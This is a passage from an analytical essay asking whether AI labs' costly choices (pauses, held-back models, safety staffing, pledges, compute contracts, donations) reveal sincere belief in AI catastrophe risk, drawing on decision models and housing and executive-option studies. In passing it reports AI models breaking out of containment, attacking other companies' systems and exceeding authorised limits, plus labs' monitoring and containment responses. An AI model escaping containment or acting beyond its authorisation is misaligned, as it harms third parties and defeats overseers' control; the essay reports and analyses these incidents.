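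The board dismissed Altman that November for not being "consistently candid" with it, but he soon returned and the directors behind the decision left. Toner later alleged that OpenAI had announced ChatGPT without telling its board beforehand (Fortune, 2024). If she is right, the launch can't have reflected the board's view of the risk, though it may have reflected Altman's.

### Choices combine probability with stakes

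Even a choice that isn't made for show depends on both how probable the chooser thinks a disaster is and how bad he thinks it would be. Suppose two labs would each gain $1 billion from launching a model. The first sees a 20% chance of a disaster that it would count as a $4 billion loss, so its expected loss is $0.8 billion and it launches. The second sees only a 1% chance, but it cares more about harm to strangers and counts the disaster as a $200 billion loss. Its expected loss is $2 billion, so it holds back. An observer who inferred probabilities from the labs' actions would wrongly conclude that the second lab thought a disaster was more likely.

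Economists study a general form of this problem under the name *state-dependent utility*, which means that how much someone values an outcome can depend on the state of the world in which they get it. In the example, doubling the probability and halving the loss leaves every choice the same, so observing the lab's choices, however many, could not separate the probability from the loss.

A bet can usually reveal what someone believes, because a dollar is worth about the same to the winner whichever horse comes first. But someone who believes there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone has no use for a bet that pays out afterwards, even at 50 to 1, so refusing it doesn't show that he thinks the risk is low. He could instead take $100 now and promise to repay up to $125 if the world survives, where $125 is his break-even point. But people also borrow on such terms because they are short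 of money, so accepting the offer wouldn't by itself show that he believes in the risk.

### When launching a model reveals nothing

A lab's choices also depend on its rivals, because holding back may only let someone else launch first. Suppose the first powerful system launched determines whether there is a catastrophe. If a lab launches, it makes a private gain G and accepts a probability p that its system causes a catastrophe, with loss L. If it holds back, it gains nothing, and a rival launches with probability q, exposing everyone to a probability r of the same loss.

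Launching is worth G − pL to the lab, and holding back is worth −qrL. The lab therefore launches if:

**G > (p − q × r) × L**

The following table applies this rule to a lab that puts its own risk at 20%.

| Chance that the rival launches | Rival's risk | Gain the lab needs before it will launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Any | More than 20% of the loss |
| 50% | 20% | More than 10% of the loss |
| 100% | 20% | Any gain at all |
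| 100% | 10% | More than 10% of the loss |
| 100% | 30% | None: it would accept a cost of up to 10% of the loss |

When an equally risky rival is certain to launch, the lab launches for any gain, whether it puts both risks at 1% or 50%. The launch then has a diagnostic ratio of 1, so readers can't infer from it how high the lab thinks the risk is. People who argue that no lab could believe its own warnings and still release new models assume that the lab could prevent the danger by stopping.

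The rule depends, however, on counting only one launch. Suppose instead that each launch adds an independent 20% risk of catastrophe. If the rival launches anyway, the total risk is 20% if the lab holds back and 36% if it launches too. The lab would then need a gain of more than 16% of the loss to justify launching, nearly as much as if it had no rival. Under this assumption, a launch does show that the lab thinks the risk is fairly low or the loss fairly small.

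The better assumption depends on the danger. If the danger is one system taking control of the world, the first launch may be the only one that matters. But each break-out like those of 2026 adds to the total harm, since OpenAI's agents and Anthropic's model escaped separately and attacked different victims. A decision to launch is therefore better evidence of a lab's beliefs about such accidents than of its beliefs about extinction.

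Holding back can be just as hard to interpret. If a lab is certain that an equally risky rival will launch, fear of the outcome gives it no reason to wait. A lab that does wait may hope that its restraint will persuade the rival to wait too. Or its leaders may think it worse to cause a catastrophe than to fail to prevent one, a distinction the rule ignores.

### A race in which the size of the catastrophe cancels out

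Tan (2026, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people do. The first to deploy pays a cost I and wins a prize V if the system is safe, which has probability π. Otherwise, both players suffer the same damage D. In the simplest version, the loser gets no share of the prize.

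Leading is then worth πV − (1 − π)D − I, and following is worth −(1 − π)D. The damage term appears in both, so it cancels in the comparison, and a player prefers to lead whenever V is greater than I/π. Suppose deployment costs $1 billion, the chance of safety is 80% and the damage would be $100 billion. A player would rather lead than follow once the prize exceeds $1.25 billion, but leading has a positive expected value only once the prize exceeds $26.25 billion. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region", because players deploy there even though they expect a loss. Doubling the damage raises the upper figure to $51.25 billion and leaves the lower one unchanged.

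This is the release rule with a rival who is certain to launch and equally risky. The size of the damage then doesn't affect the decision, but its probability still matters a little because the player wins the prize only if the system is safe. If the prize is $100 billion, deploying shows only that the player puts the chance of safety above 1%.

A player who thinks his own system is safer than his rival's has another reason to lead. If he puts his own chance of safety at 80% and the rival's at 70%, leading protects him from an extra 10% chance of $100 billion in damage. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". Here it is worth $10 billion, so the player would deploy even if the prize were worthless, and the worse he thinks a catastrophe would be, the stronger his reason to race. A rush to launch could therefore be a sign of alarm. Tan finds this reasoning in public justifications by Amodei,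 Musk and Altman. But the belief is also convenient for anyone who wants to launch anyway, and at most one of the three can be right that his own system is the safest.

Tan's result depends on three assumptions, the most important of which is that the rival will deploy if the player waits. In a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that Tan discusses, the players choose before the race begins, and mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. In that case, the size of the catastrophe does deter them. Amodei's proposal for a coordinated slowdown makes sense only if the labs' situation is closer to this model than to Tan's.

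In the simplest version, Tan also assumes that the winner takes everything, unlike in the present market, where several labs sell competing models. If the follower received 40% of the prize, a player would prefer to lead only if the prize exceeded $6.25 billion. With an equal split, no prize would be large enough. The damage would still cancel out, so a launch would be no better evidence of how bad the player thinks a catastrophe would be.

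The cancellation happens only if both players suffer equally. If the player who deploys an unsafe system also owes $30 billion that his rival doesn't, he prefers to lead only when the prize exceeds $8.75 billion, and this threshold rises with the amount he owes. Tan proposes such a liability as a remedy for the race. It would also make launches more informative, because a lab that launched would reveal how likely it thinks it is to have to pay.

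### What mortgage managers did with their own houses

A better test of belief would use a choice that people make with their own money, with no audience to impress and no rival to beat. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) looks at the choices bank managers made about their own homes. Before the 2008 financial crisis, these managers bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors. Many people later assumed that the managers knew house prices would crash and carried on for the bonuses. If they knew, they should have been careful with their own homes.

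Cheng and colleagues chose 400 middle managers who worked on mortgages from the attendee list of the securitization industry's main conference in 2006. They used public records to trace every home each manager had owned between 2000 and 2010, and did the same for 400 stock analysts who didn't cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who didn't practise real estate law. The analysts worked for similar firms and their incomes also rose during the boom, so they show how people in finance spend the extra money when they have no inside knowledge of housing. The lawyers, matched to the managers by age and location, represent the wealthy public.

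The managers were no quicker than the others to get out of housing during the boom, and they bought more. The gap was widest in 2005.

| Transactions in 2005 per 100 homeowners | Securitization managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold without a replacement | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Second homes bought, or moves to a dearer home | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |

After adjusting for age and existing second homes, the difference in purchases between managers and analysts was statistically strong, while the difference between managers and lawyers was weaker. Managers were bolder buyers relative to analysts in Southern California, where the bubble was larger, than in New York. Over the whole period, the managers' property portfolios returned 4.5 percentage points less than the analysts'. Managers who issued the securities, the people most often suspected of knowing about the bubble,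 did worse than those who invested in them.

Large bonuses might explain the purchases, since managers' average reported income when buying rose from about $246,000 before the boom to $339,000 during it. But managers who foresaw a crash should also have expected the bonuses to stop, and should have bought cheaper homes relative to their incomes. Cheng and colleagues found little sign of that, though their income data were noisy. The managers also soon sold many of the homes they had bought during the boom, which suggests they hadn't expected their incomes to fall.

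Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* (2013) objects that people who did foresee trouble also bought expensive houses. John Paulson, who bet hundreds of millions of dollars against the housing market, paid nearly $15 million for a Manhattan townhouse in 2004 and $12.8 million for a Southampton house in 2006. Steve Eisman, another famous pessimist, bought a Park Avenue apartment for nearly $7 million eight months before Lehman Brothers collapsed, and later sold it for just over $5 million.

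This is the problem of probability and stakes again. A very rich man may want a house so much that he doesn't care if it loses a third of its value, and Paulson's bet would pay him far more than the house could lose. The objection is weaker against the study, which compares groups. Anyone raising it would have to explain why managers who foresaw a crash would have bought more than analysts who didn't. The managers might have had bets of their own that weren't in the study's data, although Cheng and colleagues point out that betting against house prices was difficult and costly for an individual.

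The diagnostic ratio also shows why a large sample helps. Suppose 7% of homeowners who don't foresee a crash buy another home in a given year, compared with 3.5% of those who do. One purchase then favours the view that the buyer didn't foresee a crash by a ratio of 2. But if 21 out of 300 similar people buy, and they decide independently, the ratio is about 70. Paulson's townhouse purchase is a sample of one, and so is anything that a single chief executive does.

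In a preliminary version of the paper, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) found that real estate lawyers had done better with their homes than the managers. Some people outside the banks may therefore have judged the market more accurately than those whose pay depended on it. That would fit motivated belief, which the published study doesn't rule out. The managers' purchases are good evidence that they weren't lying about the housing market in general, but can't show whether their bonuses had shaped what they believed.

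### Executives who hold their options too long

Researchers have used share options in a similar way to find out what chief executives believe about their own companies. An option lets an executive buy shares at a fixed price, and he profits if the market price is higher. Malmendier and Tate (2015), in *Behavioral CEOs*, explain that most executives have far too much of their wealth tied to one company, since their jobs depend on it too, and that they can't sell their options or bet against the shares. A cautious executive should therefore use his options and sell the shares well before the options expire, typically after ten years.

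Malmendier and Tate class a chief executive as overconfident if he ever kept an option into its final year when the shares were already worth at least 40% more than the price at which the option let him buy them. About 40% of chief executives met that test in data from recent decades, compared with about 20% between 1980 and 1994. The measure is rough. Two databases that should have agreed had a correlation of only 0.56, and the rise may partly reflect larger option grants in the 1990s, which gave executives more chances to qualify. An executive might also hold on because he knows something good about the company, though Malmendier and Tate argue that this doesn't explain their results.

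An executive who keeps his options this long is probably sincere when he praises his company, because he is risking his own money. This test is harder to apply to beliefs about AI catastrophe. Suppose an employee of an AI lab can sell her shares for $1 million today or keep them, and expects them to be worth $1.3 million in a few years if all goes well. If AI kills everyone, the cash would be as useless to her as the shares. Extinction therefore drops out of the comparison, much as the damage does in Tan's model, and she may keep the shares whether she thinks its probability is 1% or 50%.

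Her choice does depend on disasters that she would survive. Suppose a break-out might ruin the company and make her shares worthless. If she is risk-neutral, she should keep them only if she puts the chance of that below about 23%. Keeping her shares therefore shows some confidence that lawsuits won't destroy the company. Giving up shares would show something different, and what it shows would depend on why she did it and what she got in return.

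### What lab staff have at stake

The closest equivalent to the managers' houses would be some personal exposure to the danger that the labs disagree about. Retirement saving is hard to interpret, because low saving could be a sign of great fear or great hope. Someone who expects the world to end in ten years has little reason to save for old age, but neither does someone who expects AI to make everyone rich. Someone who expects AI to take her job, meanwhile, should save more. Owning a house near the lab is mostly a bet that the AI industry will prosper.

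Staff could reveal more by how they use their own products. A lab may say publicly that its agents are safe enough to handle a customer's email and bank account. If its engineers know of serious faults, they should be slower than other people to give the agents access to their own accounts. They would suffer the harm personally and survive it, so neither a rival's launch nor the fact that money is useless after extinction would confuse the result. Alarmed labs could be tested the same way. If their staff really expect a huge botnet within a year, they should be more likely than engineers elsewhere to keep offline copies of their records.

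As in the housing study, the comparison group would matter as much as the sample. Engineers of similar age and pay at software companies that don't build frontier models would be a reasonable group, since they know about computer security but have no inside knowledge of the models. Researchers would also have to separate personal choices from company rules, because a lab might forbid its staff from connecting agents to anything.

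Property records were public, and the mortgage managers did not know that economists would later read them. But lab staff would have to agree to share records of their private accounts. Once they and their employers knew what the researchers were looking for, their use of the agents could become another message to the public.

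## What do the labs' hiring, spending and release decisions show?

Many of the labs' decisions are public, but studying employees' private choices would require their consent. The public decisions include holding back finished models, pausing training, promising computing power to safety teams and signing large contracts for chips.

Many of these decisions have a diagnostic ratio close to 1, because circumstances would have forced either a sincere lab or a pretending one to make them. A lab whose agents have just broken into another company will probably pause whatever its leaders think about extinction risk. A lab that is short of chips may delay a model even if it sees no danger in releasing it.

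### Safety staff and safety papers

The most cited count of safety staff is a rough estimate that Olson (2026) made in March for a newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. She concluded that investment in safety roles looked like "a rounding error" beside the money spent on making AI more powerful. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, which summarises the column, she found about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. OpenAI had roughly 200 of them and xAI two or three. If those figures belong to the same count, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had about 170 between them.

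The count doesn't define a safety role. An engineer who trains a model to refuse requests for weapons might work in "safety" at one lab and "product" at another. The count also gives no separate figure for Anthropic, the lab whose sincerity people argue about most. The count is more awkward for Musk, who wrote "Dario is right" in September. Someone who shared Amodei's fears would probably want more than three people at xAI working on them, though the company may have hired more in the six months between the count and his post.

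Job advertisements are a weaker guide. Epoch AI, a research group, found that growth in the labs' openings was concentrated in technical roles that help clients use AI. It also warned that a team with 20 openings could be either large and growing or brand new. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a newsletter comparison, found more open safety roles at Anthropic than at OpenAI or DeepMind, but about 40% of openings at both Anthropic and OpenAI were in sales and related work.

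In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities produced between January 2020 and March 2025. Safety and reliability accounted for 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and only 4% of their papers dealt with high-stakes areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Strauss and colleagues attribute this pattern partly to commercial incentives and partly to a preoccupation with existential risk. These motives are hard to separate, because a lab might research how to make models follow instructions out of fear of losing control of them or a desire to sell them.

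Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers. Safety's share had risen at OpenAI and slightly at DeepMind, and had clearly fallen at Anthropic. These shares may not reflect how much effort each lab puts into safety. One reader pointed out that Finke's program had apparently missed a separate website where Anthropic publishes many of its alignment posts. Another reader pointed out that labs rarely publish the research that improves their best models.

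The second objection applies to every figure of this kind. Suppose a lab runs 100 projects, ten of them on safety, and publishes them all, so safety's share of its published work is 10%. If the lab then keeps 60 of the other 90 secret, that share rises to 25% even though the lab is doing the same research. Strauss and colleagues found some sign that the number of papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be publishing less for competitive reasons.

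### Two promises

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team, Superalignment, 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's job was to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Fortune reported that month that the team had never received anything close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

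Both a worried lab and a lab that wanted to recruit worried researchers would make such a promise. Outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI was keeping it, because the company published neither its total computing power nor the team's share. The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because the 20% was a share of OpenAI's computing power in 2023, not of later totals. If that power doubled every year (an invented rate), the promised amount would be only 2.5% of the total three years later.

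The reported failure to deliver is better evidence of what OpenAI's leaders thought than the promise is. Chips were short because serving ChatGPT's customers required the same ones, and by Fortune's account OpenAI chose to let the safety team go without. That suggests its leaders thought the team's work less urgent than the announcement implied, or at least less urgent than serving customers that year.

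In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models improve. Under version 3.0, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. According to Daily Sabah, the new version has two columns, one for what Anthropic will do by itself and one for what it thinks the whole industry should do but that it won't commit to alone.

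An alarmed lab could have good reason to make this change, because under the release rule a pause protects nobody if an equally dangerous rival is certain to go ahead. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the pledge, so it could have made this argument then. A lab that never meant to pause would also have dropped the pledge around now, when its models were becoming powerful enough for the pledge to matter. The change is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic believes.

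Anthropic's dropped pledge is better evidence of how little a lab loses by breaking a promise. Anthropic did lose some goodwill. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Fortune's Nolan (2026) describes mounting criticism from an AI safety community that the company once counted as its closest ally. But nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic completed the largest public share offering on record. Listeners should probably discount the next voluntary promise from any lab, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises to admit outside evaluators.

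### Models that labs held back

OpenAI set the precedent in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote passable paragraphs. Citing the danger of misuse, it released a small version in February and the full one only in November. OpenAI had no commercial product at the time, so the delay cost it little in sales, and it brought considerable attention. In the Straits Times column *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, Olson notes that nothing happened after the full release except more intrigue about OpenAI's work. The harmless outcome doesn't prove the fear was insincere, since people can sincerely worry about things that turn out well. But OpenAI gave up so little that the decision is almost no evidence either way.

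Olson's column mainly criticized Anthropic. In April 2026 the company said its Claude Mythos Preview model was too dangerous to release widely because it could find unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers. It gave access only to a few vetted companies, including Apple and Amazon, which would help fix the flaws first. Olson detected "the strong whiff of a marketing strategy" and mentioned the share offering Anthropic was preparing. She conceded, though, that outsiders couldn't tell how far the company was exaggerating without access to the model.

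Outsiders could check more of Anthropic's claims about this model than of the claims that GPT-2 was dangerous. A software company can tell whether a reported flaw in its product is real, so Anthropic would have been caught quickly if it had invented any. That makes the model's ability credible but doesn't settle Anthropic's motive, because a marketer with a really powerful product would also want to show it off. Anthropic gave up sales to everyone outside the vetted group, which is some evidence of sincere concern, but weaker evidence if it lacked the chips to serve a large model to everyone and had to start with a few customers anyway.

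The charge would be easier to judge if Anthropic had said in advance what would end the restriction. We would expect a lab worried about attackers to open access once the software companies have repaired the flaws, and a lab interested in publicity to do so once the attention fades or it has more chips.

When Meta delayed its agent Muse, it gave up some months of use and revenue, but it hadn't publicly promised a release date, so outsiders had none to compare with the actual one. The delay supports Zuckerberg's claim that competition encourages some caution, but it doesn't show what he thinks about dangers that wouldn't deter customers.

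OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra was more expensive. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that the company had shelved a release planned for October because, in internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, confirms that the company held the model back and says its new safety requirements slow its releases. Customers could still buy the earlier GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI lost only the extra sales that a better model would have brought.

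However, a model that exceeds its instructions is also a defective product, and OpenAI had particular reason to avoid selling one after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A company that thought extinction impossible might have done the same. The decision is fair evidence that OpenAI believed its own test results and expected the next incident to be damaging.

### Pauses after the break-outs

OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold longer. The company reported significant costs and delays, and expanded its automated monitoring to cover much more of its models' tool use.

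The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power that the monitored work uses, a figure unrelated to the 20% promised in 2023. Because the cost is continuing, outsiders can learn more from it than from a two-week pause. In a hypothetical example, a lab that spends $1 billion a year running the models it monitors would spend another $200 million on monitoring. If monitoring prevented half of all break-outs and each one cost the lab $1 billion in claims and lost business, it would pay for itself if the lab expected at least one break-out every two and a half years. OpenAI had two within about ten weeks. The spending therefore shows that the company takes break-outs seriously, but a lab that feared nothing worse would pay for monitoring too.

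In the second of those break-outs, which led to the September pause, a model in training got limited internet access through a configuration error and reached another company's chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. It then set teams of agents to attack its own defences. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes OpenAI as saying the agents found weaknesses in "almost every one" of the services that still had a connection.

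NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's internal systems and found several more vulnerabilities. Their findings show that the weaknesses were real, but not how much the pause cost or why OpenAI chose 11 days.

OpenAI's decision to keep training without live internet access is more informative than its pause after the second break-out in one summer, since nearly any company would have stopped then to look for the cause. OpenAI could have repaired the known faults and reconnected, but in its November post it still called offline training the responsible approach. A lab that wanted only to look careful might have quietly reconnected by then. But a third incident would have been very embarrassing, and that alone is enough reason to stay offline.

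Anthropic's decisions are harder to interpret. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 19 August that the company saw no need to pause. Yet after its own models reached outside systems, Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes both steps, based on the prospectus Anthropic filed for its share offering.

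These steps don't fit the idea that the lab using the most alarming language takes the strongest action first, although OpenAI had also had the larger incident. Stopping a safety test also isn't obviously a sacrifice. It delays the model's release if the lab insists on finishing the test first, but a lab that releases the model anyway saves money and learns less about the danger.

### Anthropic's delay in November

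On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of text. The delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its *weights*, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. The company was also moving more than 100 technical staff from frontier development to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei might extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January.

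Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the delay (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). No written promise required it either, since Anthropic had dropped its pause pledge in February. That makes the delay better evidence than most of the other decisions. It also went further than some readers of the prospectus expected. A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026) had concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did, and that the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

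However, the prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in pretraining a new frontier model, which it attributed to protecting the weights and other intellectual property from theft. This may well be the same delay. If so, Anthropic had made at least part of the decision before the share offering, and for a reason that any company with a valuable secret would have. Alignment would then be either a later addition to the explanation or a second reason to wait longer.

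A rough estimate suggests that the delay cost Anthropic little relative to its value. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, or about $7.8 billion for six weeks. If the new model would have raised revenue by 10% (an invented figure), releasing it six weeks late cost about $0.8 billion, or about 0.05% of the company's $1.5 trillion value. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, and a rise of about 0.05% would be enough to cover the loss. The jump doesn't prove that Amodei expected one, and investors may have been responding to something else in his essay. But if investors now reward a delay like this, a lab that wasn't alarmed would gain by copying it.

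The main risk may be falling behind rivals, which Anthropic named in its prospectus. Money was less of a constraint. By Mowshowitz's account, the company had $131 billion on hand before it listed and raised another $81 billion by listing.

The delay is also too short to show how worried Amodei is. Suppose Anthropic counted the damage from the botnet he fears, say $300 billion, as its own loss, and expected the extra work to reduce the risk by a tenth. A six-week delay would then be worth at least $0.8 billion to the company if it put the chance of such an attack above about 2.6%. An executive who privately put the chance at 3% would therefore make the same decision to delay as one who put it at 20%.

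A chip shortage is another possible explanation. Anthropic rents computing power from Musk's SpaceXAI. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes a passage from Anthropic's prospectus in which the company expected to receive the last of that capacity in December 2026. A lab waiting for those chips might have started in January anyway. Amodei's explanation doesn't suggest this, and Anthropic has other suppliers, but outsiders can't rule it out without seeing the company's schedule.

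The transfer of staff is harder to explain that way. The number of people moved is more than a quarter of the number Olson counted in safety at all four labs combined, though she may define safety staff differently than Anthropic does. People who do pretraining have less to do while it is on hold, so lending them to alignment for six weeks is a smaller sacrifice than it seems. If most of them are still working on alignment after the run begins, the evidence will be considerably stronger.

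### Computing contracts, elections and a postponed listing

Anthropic's spending on precautions is small compared with what it has agreed to spend on computing. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* cites a New York Times tally of computing commitments worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade, some of them conditional. Anthropic has committed at least $110 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI. In the first half of 2026, computing and infrastructure cost it $8.95 billion, or 55% of its revenue.

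These contracts show that Anthropic expects high demand for AI. They don't show that it thinks AI is safe, because a lab that is alarmed may still want to stay ahead of its rivals if it expects them to build dangerous systems anyway. But the contracts do make stopping more expensive. At full capacity, Anthropic will owe SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month, or $4.3 billion over six weeks, whether or not it is training a new model. It can use the chips to serve existing customers during a short delay, but might struggle to keep them all in use during a long one.

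Amodei wrote in a November essay that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. A lab that took this possibility seriously would want contracts it could leave, and would pay more for them. A clause that released Anthropic from its payments during a safety halt would therefore be better evidence of sincerity than his statement, because the supplier would have charged for the clause.

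Election spending is easier to check, because American campaign groups must report their donors. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) describes Leading the Future, a group that opposes rules that would "unduly constrain or delay AI development". It is spending millions on at least 48 races for Congress. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that owns part of OpenAI, and the firm's two founders gave a combined $50 million. Guardrails Alliance formed to oppose the group, and Anthropic said in February that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

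The donations reveal policy preferences. Brockman could fear AI and still think most proposed rules would do more harm than good, or prefer one federal law to fifty state laws. Leading the Future says it wants a strong national framework. His donation is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's calls for mandatory federal rules. OpenAI says the Brockmans gave the money personally, so the donation may show only that the company's leaders disagree.

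The New York Times reported in September that the couple had backed out of a pledge to give the group another $25 million. If that is right, Brockman may have changed his mind after the summer's break-outs. He may also have wanted to avoid criticism while his company was asking for regulation. Withdrawing a donation saves the donor money, so it is weak evidence that he sincerely changed his mind.

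Altman has also reportedly delayed OpenAI's stock market listing on safety grounds. An executive worried about safety could sensibly wait, because a listed company has to answer to shareholders who may dislike pauses. But a company still explaining two break-outs to its customers might also wait to get a better share price, and it loses less by waiting if it can raise money privately. OpenAI filed its first listing documents confidentially, so outsiders can't tell whether it had planned a date or what that date was.

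### The decisions compared

The last column of this table is a judgement about how far each decision separates a sincere lab from a strategic one.

| Decision and what prompted it | What the lab gave up | Could outsiders check? | Sincere explanation | Rival explanation | How far it separates them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's staged release, 2019; voluntary | Nine months of wider use, few sales | The delay, yes | Fear of misuse | Publicity | Hardly |
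| OpenAI's 20% computing pledge, 2023; voluntary | Reportedly far less than it promised | No | Fear of losing control of AI | Recruitment | The failure counts somewhat against sincerity |
| Anthropic's dropped pause pledge, February 2026; competition | Some goodwill | Yes, the policy is public | Pausing alone doesn't help | The pledge was about to become expensive | Hardly |
| Restricted release of Mythos, April 2026; voluntary, or a shortage of chips | Sales to most customers | The software flaws, yes | Fear of attackers | Publicity | A little |
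| Meta's delay of Muse, 2026; customers | Some months of use | Barely | Concern about security | Unfinished product | Hardly |
| OpenAI's August pause; a break-out | Two weeks of training, more for its largest run | Partly | Fear of worse break-outs | Legal and commercial damage | Hardly |
| OpenAI's September pause; a break-out | 11 days, then live internet access in training | Partly, through METR and Redwood | Fear of worse break-outs | Embarrassment | A little, because training stayed offline |
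| Anthropic's halted tests and training environments; break-outs | Unclear | Barely | Fear of more break-outs | Legal damage | Hardly |
| GPT-6.1 Astra held back; internal tests and customers | Extra sales from a better model | The absence of a release, yes | The model exceeds its limits | The same fault makes it a poor product | A little |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, November 2026; voluntary, or theft and a shortage of chips | Six weeks or more, and the work of over 100 staff | Barely | Alignment isn't good enough | Goodwill, trade secrets | Somewhat |
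| Anthropic's computing contracts; demand | Up to $807 billion, partly conditional | Mostly, through the prospectus | Rivals will build AI anyway | Profit | Hardly |
| Brockman's donations; voluntary | $25 million | Yes | Bad rules would do harm | Protecting sales | Hardly, for beliefs about risk |
| OpenAI's postponed listing; voluntary, or break-outs | Unclear | No | Freedom to pause | A better price later | Hardly |

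Adding these rows up would be a mistake because OpenAI's two pauses and its decision about GPT-6.1 Astra all followed from the same series of incidents, and a company managing its reputation would have made the same three decisions.

### Do the reassuring firms take more precautions than they admit to?

A lab that plays down the danger in public but fears it in private might reveal this by spending more on containment and alignment than its public view justifies. Suppose a lab says its only reason to worry is ordinary liability, which it puts at a 1% chance each year of a $10 billion claim. It should then spend at most about $100 million a year to remove that risk. If it spends $1 billion, it must think a claim is more likely, or the damage greater, than it says.

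Meta doesn't give enough information for this test. Thomas reported that Zuckerberg says Meta uses independent evaluators in several areas and devotes the "significant majority" of its computing power to products that meet users' immediate needs instead of AI that improves itself. He presents this division of computing power as ordinary business. But self-improving AI is what alarms Amodei most, so a head of Meta who secretly shared that alarm might divide the computing power in much the same way, as might one who had fallen behind in building such systems. "Significant majority" also leaves room for a large self-improvement programme, since 30% of Meta's computing power would still be an enormous amount.

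His public claims are also hard to test against his conduct. He wrote that "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind", so even heavy spending on alignment would be consistent with them. Only precautions that no customer or court would reward could contradict him. Huang's claim is easier to contradict, because he called the danger zero. But Nvidia mainly sells chips to the companies that train frontier models, so most precautions against a dangerous model would appear in its customers' accounts, not its own.

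Critics have also looked less closely at these firms. Neither Olson's four labs nor Finke's three included Meta. Strauss and colleagues did include it, but they didn't collect the papers on its website by hand, and they say their sample probably understates the companies' influence as a result. Anthropic's critics, meanwhile, could compare its conduct with more than 90 pages of risk factors in its prospectus. If a reader finds more gaps between words and deeds at Anthropic and OpenAI than at Meta, the reason may be only that outsiders have examined those two more closely.

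## Do the labs say the same to investors, in private and before they had a stake?

Anthropic's prospectus contains a long account of AI risk written for people who could sue if it misled them. Outsiders have no such account from Meta. They can use the prospectus for a new test of whether someone has slanted a reading for one audience. A slanted reading should change when the speaker addresses a different audience, faces a different penalty for a false statement, or has something different to gain.

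Suppose an executive tells the public that the risk of catastrophe is 20%, and in the same week tells investors that it is 5%. He held only one belief that week, so the difference, about 1.6 in log-odds, must come from slant. We can't tell from it which audience, if either, heard what he believes. The theory of several audiences implies that the more private statement isn't automatically the honest one.

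Matching statements to investors and the public would be weaker evidence of what an executive believes than conflicting ones. Investors can read his public essays, so he may have to give both groups the same figure whether he believes it or not.

### What Anthropic told investors in writing

American law requires companies that sell shares to the public to publish a prospectus describing their business and the risks it faces. Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026 and warned in it that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it run with a high degree of autonomy. The risk factors take up 93 of the document's 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

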